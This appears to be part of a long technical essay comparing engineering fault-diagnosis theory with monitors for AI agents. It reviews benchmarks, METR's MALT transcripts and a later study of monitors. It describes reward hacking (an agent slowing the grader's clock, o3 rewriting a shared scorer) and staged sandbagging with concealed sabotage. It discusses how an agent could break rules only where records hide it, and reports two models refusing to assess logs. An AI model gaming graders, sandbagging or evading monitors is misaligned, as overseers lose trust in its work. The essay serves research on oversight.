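Measuring how far an agent is from its usual state can detect a failure but not identify its cause. The agent may be confused, misinformed by a tool, deliberately breaking a rule, or handling an unusual but legitimate request. A misinformed agent may also look entirely normal. In the archive example, an agent that correctly processed the output of a clock that runs fast would have little reason to behave strangely at any step.

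The 4,096 activations might contain a fault signature, which a single number cannot provide. Naagarajan and Streif searched for such a signature with sparse dictionaries, which describe the activations as combinations of many learned units. They found almost no unit that was active in failing runs and inactive in trusted ones, and the best units separated the two no better than the best of an equal number of random directions. Their labels record whether a run failed but not why, so the search could not have found a pattern specific to deliberate misbehavior.

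### Finding the decisive step

An investigator who knows where a run went wrong can look for the cause there. SILENT-Bench divides failures into *omissions*, in which the agent stops while the goal is still achievable, and *harmful actions*, which make the goal impossible to achieve. For example, an agent that should move a passenger to a later flight commits an omission if it hands the passenger to a human instead, because somebody can still make the change. Cancelling the booking would be a harmful action if no tool can restore it.

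Naagarajan and Streif use replay to tell these apart. For every task, τ-bench has a list of correct actions, and applying them to a fresh database produces the target state. The replay program repeats progressively longer beginnings of a failed run, each time on a fresh copy of the database, then applies the correct actions and checks whether the database still reaches the target. The *decisive step* is the first one after which the target can no longer be reached, and finding it requires no judgment from a person or language model.

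Only 66 of the 596 failures, or 11%, had a decisive step. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. For the rest, SILENT-Bench labels the point at which the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run. A rule that always names the last step therefore agreed with the labels 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs by Llama models. A rule that names the step with the most unusual activations agreed only 12% to 53% of the time.

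The last-step rule scores high because of how people wrote the labels. On 38 failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step, the best position-only rule was right 44% of the time, against 43% for random guessing. GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule because it tended to name an early cause, while the label marked the later step where the agent surrendered. Another judge, Mistral-24B, improved from 41% to 85% on one airline set after the prompt explained the labelling convention. The paper recommends that researchers report how much a method gains over the best rule that ignores the content of the run.

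The decisive step would be the same whether the agent cancelled the booking by mistake, on false information or on purpose, so confirming that step does not identify the cause. In the other 89% of failures, the agent left out a necessary action, so there is no wrong action to examine. The database ends up in the same state whether the agent gave up because it could not do the task or could have done it and chose not to.

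### Checks on what agents do with their tools

Agents have no mass balance, but some relations should hold in any honest and competent run. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes what may be the closest equivalent, a rule for software that runs agents. Every change in the outside world must match a log entry for an approved and executed action, and vice versa. A change without an entry suggests that something bypassed the approval system, and an entry without a change suggests a false log or an action that silently failed. But the rule compares only the type of action and its target, so an agent with approval to edit a customer's record would pass even if it wrote the wrong address.

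When a task's requirements are known, checking a run against them can work better than measuring how far it departs from normal. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's wording, tool use and other visible features, then applies a cumulative-sum test to its prediction errors. On one set of runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. A simple program that recalculated the agent's reported total from its tool results caught 60% of failures on the same runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the figure to 96%, and neither check flagged a healthy run. On 120 later runs, the same two checks, unchanged, caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms.

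The learned monitor also depended heavily on its calibration. When calibrated on one model and tested on another, it scored an AUROC of 0.527, close to guessing, and flagged 75% of the second model's healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885. When Dubey made an agent's word choice more random, a monitor calibrated on equally random runs still flagged 36% of healthy runs. The fixed checks avoid this problem, but they work only for tasks with a total to recalculate and a known list of calls, which the mass balance of a tank doesn't need.

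Neither approach can recognise a wrong value that looks plausible, unless the monitor has an outside source to compare it with. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults in the tools of four agents. In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong answer, which they call a fabrication. When the fault was partial data, as in the example, the share was 38.3%.

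Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that checks the agent's answer against the tool outputs, mostly with ordinary code, and prompts the agent to correct any mismatch. Fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data. A total calculated from half the rows passes the check because it matches the rows the agent received. The monitor also runs only after a tool reports an error, and a truncated table doesn't cause one. It did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

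In a further experiment, the researchers instructed the agents to report missing data and never to make up a value. Fabrications fell from 15% to 6% when a tool had explicitly denied permission, but did not fall when it had returned partial data (38% before, 40% after). An instruction to be honest cannot help an agent that has not noticed a problem, so most of the wrong answers from partial data, though counted as "fabrications", were probably failures to notice the missing data rather than deliberate misbehavior.

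### Claims, logs and permission

Some agents report the result of a tool call that never took place. The code around the model can be partly responsible for this, even though it looks like lying. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examines transcripts from 13 agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In one set of tests, agents reported results from calls that never took place in 0% to at least 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

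Among the commercial models, 469 runs in that set contained no executed call. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool request and its final answer in a single response. The surrounding code treated any final answer as the end of the run, so it never carried out the request. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this code and in 93.5% with a different interface. The models also stated results they had not received, so the code was not the only cause. But comparing the agent's claims with the log would reveal only that a call was missing.

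A more detailed log can separate some causes of failure. Gurram altered one argument of a tool call after the agent had written it and before the tool ran, for example by changing London to Manchester. The log kept both versions, so a difference between them showed that the fault arose after the agent's request. In 157 cases, the agent failed a task it had completed correctly without the change, because the right call never ran. The agent's request was correct in 152 of those cases, but an investigator who saw only the executed calls would have blamed the agent for asking about the wrong city. The agent could have noticed that the answer was about Manchester, but it rarely did.

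Gurram's examination relied on a simulator that could supply the correct answers. A live monitor doesn't have them, and the one Gurram tested did poorly. It stopped a run at the second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that wasn't in any tool result. On tasks with checkable answers, it stopped GPT-4o-mini 186 times. In a parallel set of runs without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong ones. Part of the gap is chance variation between the two sets of runs. The number check also wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates.

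A monitor can also compare an action with what the user asked for. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to check each tool call that would change something. The model checks whether the tool suits the current subtask, whether each value can be traced to the request or to an earlier tool result, and whether the request leaves only one reasonable action. If a user wants to request 30 dollars from Daniel, a call that sends him money fails the check because it uses the wrong tool. A payment of 300 dollars fails if the user wrote 30. If the user only writes "handle it" about a payment request, paying fails because the user might have wanted to decline.

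Averaged over eleven language models, ProvenanceGuard missed fewer misaligned runs than a simple judge that answers a single question about whether the action is misaligned. On a set made up largely of vague requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of misaligned runs, compared with 44.3% for the simple judge. On a more varied set, it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4%, and it intervened in 13.0% of runs that had completed their task correctly, compared with 31.2%. Its unnecessary interventions in aligned runs were slightly more common than the simple judge's (14.5% against 10.9%), but with only 34 such runs the difference could be chance.

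ProvenanceGuard is meant to catch misunderstandings, not malicious agents. It would block an untraceable $300 payment whether the agent had made a mistake or was stealing, and the block wouldn't show which. It also uses the agent's own plan to identify the current subtask, so a dishonest agent could describe a plan that justifies its action. It can also miss false information. In the archive example, the clock was wrong, but all 400 customer numbers would have been traceable because they came from a real query result.

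### An illustrative signature table

Together, these checks can serve the same purpose as the tank's residuals. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to refund 127 dollars for an order. The company allows a refund only once the returned item has arrived, but the order record shows that the customer has not shipped it. The monitor compares the rule with the record and blocks the refund.

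Suppose instead that the monitor only records what happens, and an investigator later makes four comparisons: the refund the agent reports with the database, the calls the agent says it made with the log, the refund with the company's rule and any logged approval, and the order record with the warehouse's own list of returned items. The table is an invented illustration, and anything a row does not mention is in order.

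| Cause | Report and database | Claimed calls and log | Action and permission | Order record and warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the order's status | agree | agree | conflict | agree |
| By chance, the agent skips a check that it nearly always makes | agree | agree | conflict | agree |
| The agent knows that the item has not arrived and pays anyway | agree | agree | conflict | agree |
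| A manager approved an exception, but the log lost the message | agree | agree | conflict | agree |
| The order record wrongly says that the item has arrived | agree | agree | agree | conflict |
| The log lost the refund call | agree | conflict | agree | agree |
| The surrounding code ended the run before the refund call, and the agent reported success | conflict | conflict | agree | agree |
| The agent reports a refund that it knows it never made | conflict | conflict | agree | agree |

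The four comparisons can identify a wrong order record or a lost refund call as the cause. They cannot distinguish between a misreading, a chance slip, a deliberate violation and a lost approval, because all four produce the same pattern. Asking the manager would settle whether there was an approval. Telling the other three apart requires knowing whether the agent recognised the order's status and whether it would make the same payment again, and the comparisons measure neither. The last two rows of the table also match each other, so the table cannot show whether a false report of a refund was a lie.

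An agent that misbehaves deliberately may also be able to change its own signature. A refund agent with permission to edit orders could mark an item as returned before paying the refund, much as the clinical-trial agent overwrote laboratory values. The refund would then satisfy the company's rule, and only the comparison with the warehouse would show a conflict, as it would if the order record had been wrong from the start. The investigator would have to find the agent's edit in the log to tell the two cases apart.

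## A sticking valve, and when a fault can be diagnosed at all

A signature table compares readings at one moment, but a transcript is a sequence of events. Many machines also produce records of this kind, and a machine's fault may show up only in the order of events. In the early 1990s, control engineers began to build a theory that defines when such a record is good enough to identify a fault and provides tests for whether a given system meets that definition.

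According to *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018), the theory grew out of the need to diagnose faults with few sensors at the carmaker Ford and at Johnson Controls, which makes heating and ventilation systems. A researcher from Johnson Controls argued that sudden faults, such as a jammed valve or a failed pump, called for a coarse model in which the system jumps between a few states. Slow drifts would still need other methods, such as the equations of the water tank.

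### Four versions of one valve

Suppose the valve at the bottom of the tank is always either open or closed. A controller sends it the commands "open" and "close", and after each command a flow sensor below the valve reads "flow" or "no flow". The valve can stick only after a "close" command, once any readings are in and before the next command. From then on it stays closed whatever the controller sends. No sensor records the sticking itself.

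Without the flow sensor, the record contains only commands. If the controller alternates between opening and closing the valve, the record is "open, close, open, close" whether the valve is healthy or stuck, so waiting longer doesn't help tell the two apart.

The flow sensor reads "flow" after every "open" if the valve is healthy and "no flow" if it is stuck, so the next attempt to open the valve reveals the fault.

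However, the sensor helps only if the controller tries to open the valve. Some controllers repeat "close" as a precaution when the valve is closed. If the controller never sends "open" again, the record reads "close, no flow, close, no flow" whether the valve is stuck or healthy.

The flow sensor can also die, after which it always reads "no flow". If it dies while the valve is closed, the record from then on is the same as for a stuck valve, whatever commands are sent. An engineer can tell the two faults apart with the tank's level gauge. When an "open" command produces a "no flow" reading, the engineer can shut off the inflow and watch the level. If the level falls, water is leaving and the sensor is dead, and if it holds steady, the valve is stuck.

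### The definition

Meera Sampath, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, and four colleagues published the standard definition in 1995. A fault is *diagnosable* if there is a number n such that, once the fault has occurred and n more events have followed, every history with the same observations also contains the fault. For a single fault f, the version that Lafortune and colleagues give amounts to this:

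(∃n)(∀s ∈ L with f ∈ s)(∀t with st ∈ L) [ |t| ≥ n ⇒ (∀ω ∈ L)( P(ω) = P(st) ⇒ f ∈ ω ) ]

L is the set of all histories the system can produce, including unfinished ones. The history s contains the fault, t is any continuation of it, and |t| is the number of events in t. P turns a history into a record by erasing the events that no sensor observes, and ω is any history with the same record as s followed by t.

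Suppose the valve has a working flow sensor and the commands alternate. Let s be "close, no flow, stick" and t be "open, no flow". The record is then "close, no flow, open, no flow". With a healthy valve the last reading would have been "flow", so every history with this record contains the sticking. The valve sticks only in the pause after a "close" and its reading, so the next two events are always "open, no flow", and n = 2 is enough.

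The definition is strict because it covers every continuation. A fault that is nearly always detected, but could stay hidden in one sequence of events, is not diagnosable. The same bound n must also hold for all histories. If the controller always reopens the valve eventually but may wait arbitrarily long, no value of n works. If at least one in any ten commands must be "open", n = 20 works, since a reading follows each command.

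Whether a fault is diagnosable also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the causes. The 1995 definition groups faults into types and requires the record to identify only the type. If a stuck valve and a dead sensor belong to one type, because a technician has to visit in either case, then "open, no flow" is enough to diagnose the fault. If they are separate types, neither is diagnosable without the level gauge. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) makes a distinction much like the one between detection and isolation. It calls a system diagnosable if the record shows that a fault has occurred, and *isolatable* if the record shows which type.

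The theory assumes that the system can always produce another event and never runs through an endless series of events that no sensor observes. The tests described below also require the system to have a finite number of states. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia point out in *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations* that the theory also implicitly assumes sensors never miss or misreport an event they are meant to observe. Engineers can partly relax this last assumption by treating a broken sensor as another fault, as with the dead flow sensor.

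An agent's run ends, which violates the assumption that another event is always possible. For systems that halt, *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) adds an artificial "Stop" event that repeats forever. A fault in such a system is diagnosable only if no finished history with the fault leaves the same record as one without it.

### Checking a system against the definition

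Sampath and her colleagues first checked systems with a *diagnoser*. This program reads the record and lists every state the system could be in, marking each F if the fault has occurred on the way there and N if it has not.

For the valve with a working flow sensor and a controller that may repeat "close", the list starts with "closed, N" and "stuck, F", because the valve may already have stuck. After "open, flow", only "open, N" remains. After "open, no flow", only "stuck, F" remains, so the diagnoser can report the fault with certainty. But "close, no flow" leaves both entries on the list, and those two events can repeat without end.

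A system fails the definition only if its diagnoser has an *indeterminate cycle*, a loop of ambiguous lists that a single faulty history and a single healthy one can both follow for ever. The repeated "close" commands form such a loop. They would not if a stuck valve made its motor hum at the next command and a microphone recorded the hum. The list would still contain "stuck, F" after every quiet "close", because the valve might have stuck since that command, but the next command would reveal the fault.

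A diagnoser can become very large. A system with ten states has twenty combinations of state and mark, which allow about a million different lists. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001), in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, proposed a faster test that doesn't require building a diagnoser. Yoo and Lafortune independently found one at about the same time.

The faster test looks for a counterexample: two histories with the same record, one with the fault and one without, that can both continue indefinitely. It runs two copies of the system side by side, and the fault can occur only in the left copy. An observable event must happen in both copies at once, while an unobservable event can happen in one copy alone. For a system with ten states, there are at most 200 combinations to examine.

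*A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) states that the fault is undiagnosable if and only if the pair can reach a loop in which the left copy has the fault throughout, the right copy does not, and the left copy takes at least one step. The last condition excludes loops in which only the right copy moves, because these don't show that a faulty system can keep running unnoticed.

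Both copies of the valve start closed and healthy, and then the left one sticks. If the controller can repeat "close", both copies can go through "close, no flow" and return to where they were. This is a forbidden loop, so the sticking is not diagnosable. If the commands alternate, the next command is "open". The left copy can then give only "no flow" and the right copy only "flow", so the pair cannot continue and there is no loop.

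The table shows the result for each version of the valve. The right copy may have any fault except sticking, including a dead sensor.

| Version | Record that both copies can share for ever | Is sticking diagnosable? |
|---|---|---|
| No flow sensor, alternating commands | open, close, … | No |
| Flow sensor, alternating commands | none | Yes, within 2 events |
| Flow sensor, "close" can repeat without limit | close, no flow, … | No |
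| Flow sensor, at least one "open" in any ten commands | none | Yes, within 20 events |
| Flow sensor that can die, alternating commands | open, no flow, close, no flow, … | No |
| The same, with a reliable level gauge read after each flow reading | none | Yes, within 3 events |

*A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) extends this kind of loop test to other sensor failures. Engineers can also combine the theory with continuous measurements. Sampath later applied it to paper feeders in Xerox printers, where the results of a separate continuous diagnosis entered the model as readings from a "virtual" sensor. In the tank, "r1 is below its threshold" could be such a reading.

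### Faults that probably come to light

The strict definition rejects some systems that would be good enough in practice. Suppose the controller picks each command at random, with probability 0.1 for "open" and 0.9 for "close". An endless series of "close" commands is possible, so the sticking is not diagnosable. But the chance that a stuck valve stays hidden after m commands is 0.9ᵐ, which falls below 1% after 44 commands.

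*Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems* (Thorsley and Teneketzis, 2005) defines two weaker properties for systems with known probabilities. The stronger one, *A-diagnosability*, still requires certainty before anyone declares a fault, but it allows a fault to go undetected as long as the chance of that falls to zero as more events follow. The valve with random commands is A-diagnosable. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* shows how to calculate the average detection delay and its spread. For this valve, the first "open" comes after ten commands on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5.

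*AA-diagnosability* also drops the requirement of certainty about the fault itself. For any level of confidence below 100%, a long enough record must almost surely raise the probability of the fault above that level. Suppose that the flow sensor gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, independently each time. No record can then prove that the valve is stuck, because a series of misreadings could have produced the same record with a healthy valve. But each "no flow" after an "open" is nine times as likely with a stuck valve as with a healthy one. If the odds that the valve had stuck were 1 to 1,000 before the first such reading, three in a row raise the probability to 42%, and five raise it to 98%.

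This works only because the misreadings are independent. A dead sensor gives the same wrong reading every time, so repetition adds nothing. Bayes' rule, which updates the odds between two causes in light of the evidence, shows why:

P(stuck | record) / P(dead | record) = [P(record | stuck) / P(record | dead)] × [P(stuck) / P(dead)]

If every possible record is as likely under one fault as under the other, the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds never change. If valves stick three times as often as sensors die, an engineer who always blames the valve will be right 75% of the time, however many readings they take. *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* distinguishes between systems that allow some fixed chance of error when declaring a fault and systems in which engineers can make that chance as small as they like. In this example, more readings can't bring the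 chance of error below 25%.

The probabilistic properties are also harder to check. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) showed that testing for A-diagnosability is PSPACE-hard, and *Verification of AA-Diagnosability in Probabilistic Finite Automata is PSPACE-Hard* (2019) showed the same for AA-diagnosability. Every known method for solving PSPACE-hard problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

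A more serious limitation for detecting deliberate misbehavior is that the engineer must know the probabilities, including any that change after the fault occurs. The figure of 0.9ᵐ assumes that the controller keeps choosing commands as before. A saboteur who jammed the valve and also controlled the commands would never send "open", so the figure would no longer apply. The strict definition requires every continuation to reveal the fault, so it does cover the saboteur, provided that the model includes everything the saboteur can do.

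### Choosing inputs that separate the causes

When a record is consistent with two causes, an engineer can add a sensor or change the commands to tell them apart. Halving the tank's inflow was an example of active diagnosis, which Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis extended to the commands that a controller sends in normal operation. Their example has a pump, a single flow sensor, and a valve that can stick open or closed. The controller must start the pump and open the valve when there is demand, and stop the pump and close the valve when demand ends, but it can choose the order of the commands in each pair.

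Suppose the controller opens the valve before it starts the pump, and later stops the pump before it closes the valve. A valve that has stuck open then never causes an odd reading, because the pump never runs when the valve should be closed. The controller could also meet the demand by starting the pump before it opens the valve and stopping the pump after it closes the valve. The pump would then run briefly at both ends of the cycle while the valve should be closed. Any flow at those moments would show that the valve has stuck open, so the fault could be diagnosed.

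Sampath and colleagues' method starts from a controller that allows every acceptable order and removes only as much behavior as it must to make the faults diagnosable. The resulting controller may still sometimes open the valve before starting the pump, as long as it starts the pump first the next time.

Campbell and Nikoukhah (2004), in *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection*, took a similar approach to systems that engineers describe with equations. They add a test signal to the normal input, and keep it small and often brief so that it doesn't disturb the system. A related paper by Nikoukhah and Campbell, *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection in Uncertain Sampled-Data Systems*, states what the signal has to achieve. Let A₀(v) be the set of outputs that a healthy system could produce in response to a signal v, and A₁(v) the set that a failed system could produce. The signal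 is *proper* if the two sets have nothing in common:

A₀(v) ∩ A₁(v) = ∅

Suppose the valve can open partway. A healthy valve opened by v percent passes between 0.8v and 1.2v litres a minute, a stuck valve passes nothing, and the flow meter can be wrong by up to 1 litre a minute. The meter could then show anything from 0.8v − 1 to 1.2v + 1 for a healthy valve, and anything from −1 to 1 for a stuck one. These ranges do not overlap if 0.8v − 1 is greater than 1, which means that v must exceed 2.5. Opening the valve by 3% therefore always shows whether it is stuck, but opening it by 2% may not. Large proper signals are usually easy to find, so Nikoukhah and Campbell look for the smallest.

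Sometimes no test signal can distinguish between two faults. A valve stuck shut and a dead flow sensor both give a reading of "no flow" whatever the command, so only another sensor can tell them apart.

### How much carries over to AI agents

These tests need a model of every history, honest or dishonest, that the system can produce, and nobody has one for a learned agent. A language model running on a computer has a finite number of states, but far too many to list, and a model of the whole system would also have to cover the databases, customers and other programs that the agent deals with. The fault is also harder to specify. A valve sticking is a single event with known consequences, but no comparable event in a transcript marks an agent recognising that a customer has not returned an item and deciding to pay the refund anyway.

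The theory therefore cannot certify that a monitor will identify deliberate misbehavior. A certificate based on an incomplete model could do harm. If the designers of a refund monitor didn't account for managers' approvals going missing from the log, the paired-copy test might find no innocent history that matches an unauthorised refund. The monitor would then treat every missing approval as proof of a violation.

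The theory can still be used to show that a fault cannot be diagnosed, because this doesn't require a complete model. One pair of histories is enough. If an honest process and a deliberate one leave the same record, a monitor that reads only that record must treat them alike, however capable it is. The same is true on average if the two processes produce each possible record equally often. A monitor that flagged 90% of the deliberate violations would then also flag 90% of the honest errors, and its AUROC for telling them apart would be 0.5.

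Showing that two records are the same is much harder. In the refund example, a misreading, a chance slip and a deliberate violation all gave the same results in four comparisons, but the full transcripts might differ, for instance in the reasoning. One monitor's failure also doesn't prove that the information is missing, since it might be found with a different model or prompt.

An agent, unlike a valve, can exploit gaps in a record. Lafortune and colleagues relate diagnosability to *opacity*, a computer security property they paraphrase as "plausible deniability". A system is opaque if every history that contains a secret leaves the same record as some history that doesn't. A fault can be undiagnosable with far less overlap, because only some faulty histories need to stay hidden. Such histories may be rare accidents for a valve, but an agent trying to avoid detection could choose them, breaking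 a rule only where an honest error would leave the same record.

Stopping an agent early can create such gaps. Sampath and colleagues show that restricting a diagnosable system can make it undiagnosable, because its history may end before the event that would have revealed the fault. An operator who halts an agent at the first suspicious command may prevent the damage, but won't see what the agent would have done next. If the agent had made an honest mistake, it might have noticed and reported it.

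That leaves the engineer's two remedies, new measurements and new tests. For a new measurement, an investigator could check a second clock or the manager's mailbox. For a new test, they could run a task again, make an instruction clearer, or replay a run with one fact changed. A valve responds to a test command as it does to any other, but an agent that recognises a test may behave honestly until it is over.

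A company could also redesign the task, much as Sampath and colleagues reordered the pump and valve commands. It could require the refund agent, before paying, to write down whether the item has arrived. An agent that had misread the order would write "arrived". An agent that knew the item had not arrived might write "not arrived" and pay anyway, which would be strong evidence of a deliberate violation. But it could also write "arrived", and its record would again match that of an agent that had misread the order.

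## METR's labelled transcripts and the attempt to read intent from them

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be able to tell a deliberate violation from a misreading. To measure how well such monitors work, researchers need transcripts that people have checked and labelled. In October 2025 METR published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 such transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

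The labels mainly concern *reward hacking* and *sandbagging*. Reward hacking means raising a score so that it no longer reflects how well the task was done, for example by editing the program that grades the work. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. In an evaluation, reward hacking makes a model look more capable than it is, and sandbagging makes it look less capable.

### How METR made the labels

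Some of the bad runs in MALT are natural, meaning that nobody asked the agent to misbehave. METR found them among its existing runs by looking for implausible scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having language models classify transcripts. People then reviewed every suspected case. METR found 103 runs with reward hacking this way. In one, the agent had to make a script for training a model run faster, but it skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. This method is more likely to find hacks that leave a strange score or a telltale word, so MALT probably contains too few subtle ones.

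METR also looked for natural sandbagging and found no severe cases. The closest were 32 runs in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left. One agent said that 90% accuracy was unattainable after using half of its token budget, although people and other models had succeeded at the task. METR warns that an agent may give up like this for innocent reasons. The label shows that the agent stopped early, but not whether it was unable to continue or chose to stop.

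To get clearer cases, METR told a model to misbehave. MALT contains 1,505 such runs. In the sandbagging runs, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hidden instructions to sabotage the task, withhold the answer or imitate a weaker model, and to avoid revealing this in its code or messages. METR chose this model because its raw reasoning was available and because it followed such instructions more reliably than the alternatives. In one run, the agent planned to show some confusion, make a few reasoning errors and finally submit a formula that did not fit the data, so anyone who read only its messages would have thought it was unable to do the task.

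The reasoning in these runs often mentioned the instruction, which would have made the monitor's job too easy. METR had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrite the revealing phrases, for example changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR applied the same procedure to all reasoning traces, including those from innocent runs, and found no wrong edits in the hundred runs it checked.

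METR labels the remaining transcripts benign. People reviewed 1,014 of them. METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign and expects 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would be about 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of known natural reward hacks. METR reported its monitor results only for the reviewed transcripts.

### What the first monitors caught

METR's monitors were ordinary language models with a prompt. Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Every chunk repeated the transcript's first five messages so that the monitor knew the task. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging runs.

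Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to the detection of reward hacking but reduced the detection of sandbagging. According to METR, this is because a reward hack has to appear in the agent's actions. Code that rewrites the grader is in the transcript whether or not the agent comments on it, and an honest agent seldom has a reason to write such code. A sandbagging agent gives a wrong answer, as honest agents often do, and its plan to get the answer wrong may appear only in its reasoning. The result for reward hacking is less certain because METR had only a few hacking runs with visible reasoning.

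METR also tested whether monitors depend on clearly written reasoning. It had a model rewrite the traces to be shorter, vaguer, partly in other languages or full of digressions, and the monitors did about as well as before. But the rewriting changed the style more than the content. For example, one of the sample rewrites METR gave the model as a guide for vague reasoning still contains the word "sabotage", which a monitor could pick up on.

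Some of the misses were blatant. An agent that had to speed up a program replaced the grader's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, which made the program look a thousand times faster. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. In the terms used for the water tank, the agent had created a sensor fault. METR expects better prompts and more capable monitors to fix misses like this one.

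These figures measure how well monitors distinguished runs that contained the behavior in question from benign runs. METR was less interested in whether a monitor could tell one kind of misbehavior from another. It also treated the benign runs as a single class, so there is no separate false-alarm rate for runs in which the agent tried and failed, even though those most resemble sandbagging.

### The same test a year later

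In October 2026, Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* repeated METR's test with two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three new ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to assess the logs. They suspect that a different prompt would have overcome this, but an operator using either model with this prompt would have had no monitor.

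At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a 98% catch rate for reward hacking by GPT-5 as a monitor and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. The monitors missed some subtler hacks, but all of them caught the reward hacking in a run where OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming contest problem. The agent discovered that its program shared a code library with the grader, and changed the scoring function so that every answer passed. It wrote in its reasoning that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct".

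A different selection of runs may explain much of the gap between the higher figure for reward hacking and METR's estimate, which was based on few examples. METR's public release covers only 169 of the 403 tasks. Newer models alone cannot explain the gap, because GPT-5 was already the best monitor in METR's test, where no monitor caught more than 87% at this false-alarm rate.

The figure for sandbagging barely moved. If careless reading had caused most of the misses in 2025, a year of progress in language models should have reduced them. More likely, some of these transcripts contain too little evidence for any reader to detect sandbagging. METR had already advised against relying on transcripts to catch it, because a skilled sandbagger could look exactly like a weaker model.

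Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, of risky actions that agents took for users in ordinary use. MALT cannot be used to estimate how well a monitor would perform in daily work, because its mix of good and bad runs depends on how METR searched for runs and which ones it staged. According to OpenTools, the study arrived at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so three in five alarms were false. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and flags 5% of innocent ones would produce this ratio if about 3.6% of runs were bad.

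### Counting cases without finding them all

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehavior, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. A short calculation shows why the second job is easier. Let *p* again be the share of guilty runs, *C* the share of them that the monitor catches, and *F* its false-alarm rate. The share of all runs that the monitor flags is then *q* = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives

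*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of guilty runs and 5% of innocent ones, and flags 6.7% of an operator's runs overall. The operator can then estimate that (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, of the runs are guilty, without knowing which of the flagged runs those are.

The estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates. A 2% share of guilty runs is realistic, since *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of each of two behaviors in about 2% of real coding sessions. When guilty runs are this rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate, *F*, changes the estimate a lot. If the operator believed *F* was 4%, the same 6.7% flag rate would suggest that 3.1% of runs were guilty. If it believed *F* was 6%, the estimate would be 0.8%. The operator therefore has to measure *F* on its own runs by having people check a sample.

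The catch rate is harder to measure. People can check the runs a monitor flags, but the cases of misbehavior it misses are scattered among thousands of honest runs. For sandbagging, the available catch rates come from runs that METR staged by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. If real sandbaggers are better at hiding it than Claude was, the true catch rate is lower than the assumed one, and the estimate of how common sandbagging is will be too low.

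### Misses, false alarms and long transcripts

A monitor with a lower threshold catches more misbehavior but raises more false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off across models. They tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 responses, with one good and one bad response to each request. Some bad responses broke safety rules or contained insecure code, and others followed a misleading hint. A third group exploited a loophole in how the task was checked, for example by inventing academic references when told that nobody would verify them.

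Models that missed fewer bad responses tended to flag more good ones, with a correlation of −0.54. Along the fitted line, a miss rate ten percentage points lower goes with a false-alarm rate about four points higher, though this trend leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. A few models, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, balanced the two error rates comparatively well, while many others did worse on both than at least one other model. Most of the models were cheap, because the researchers wanted monitors that a company could afford to run all the time.

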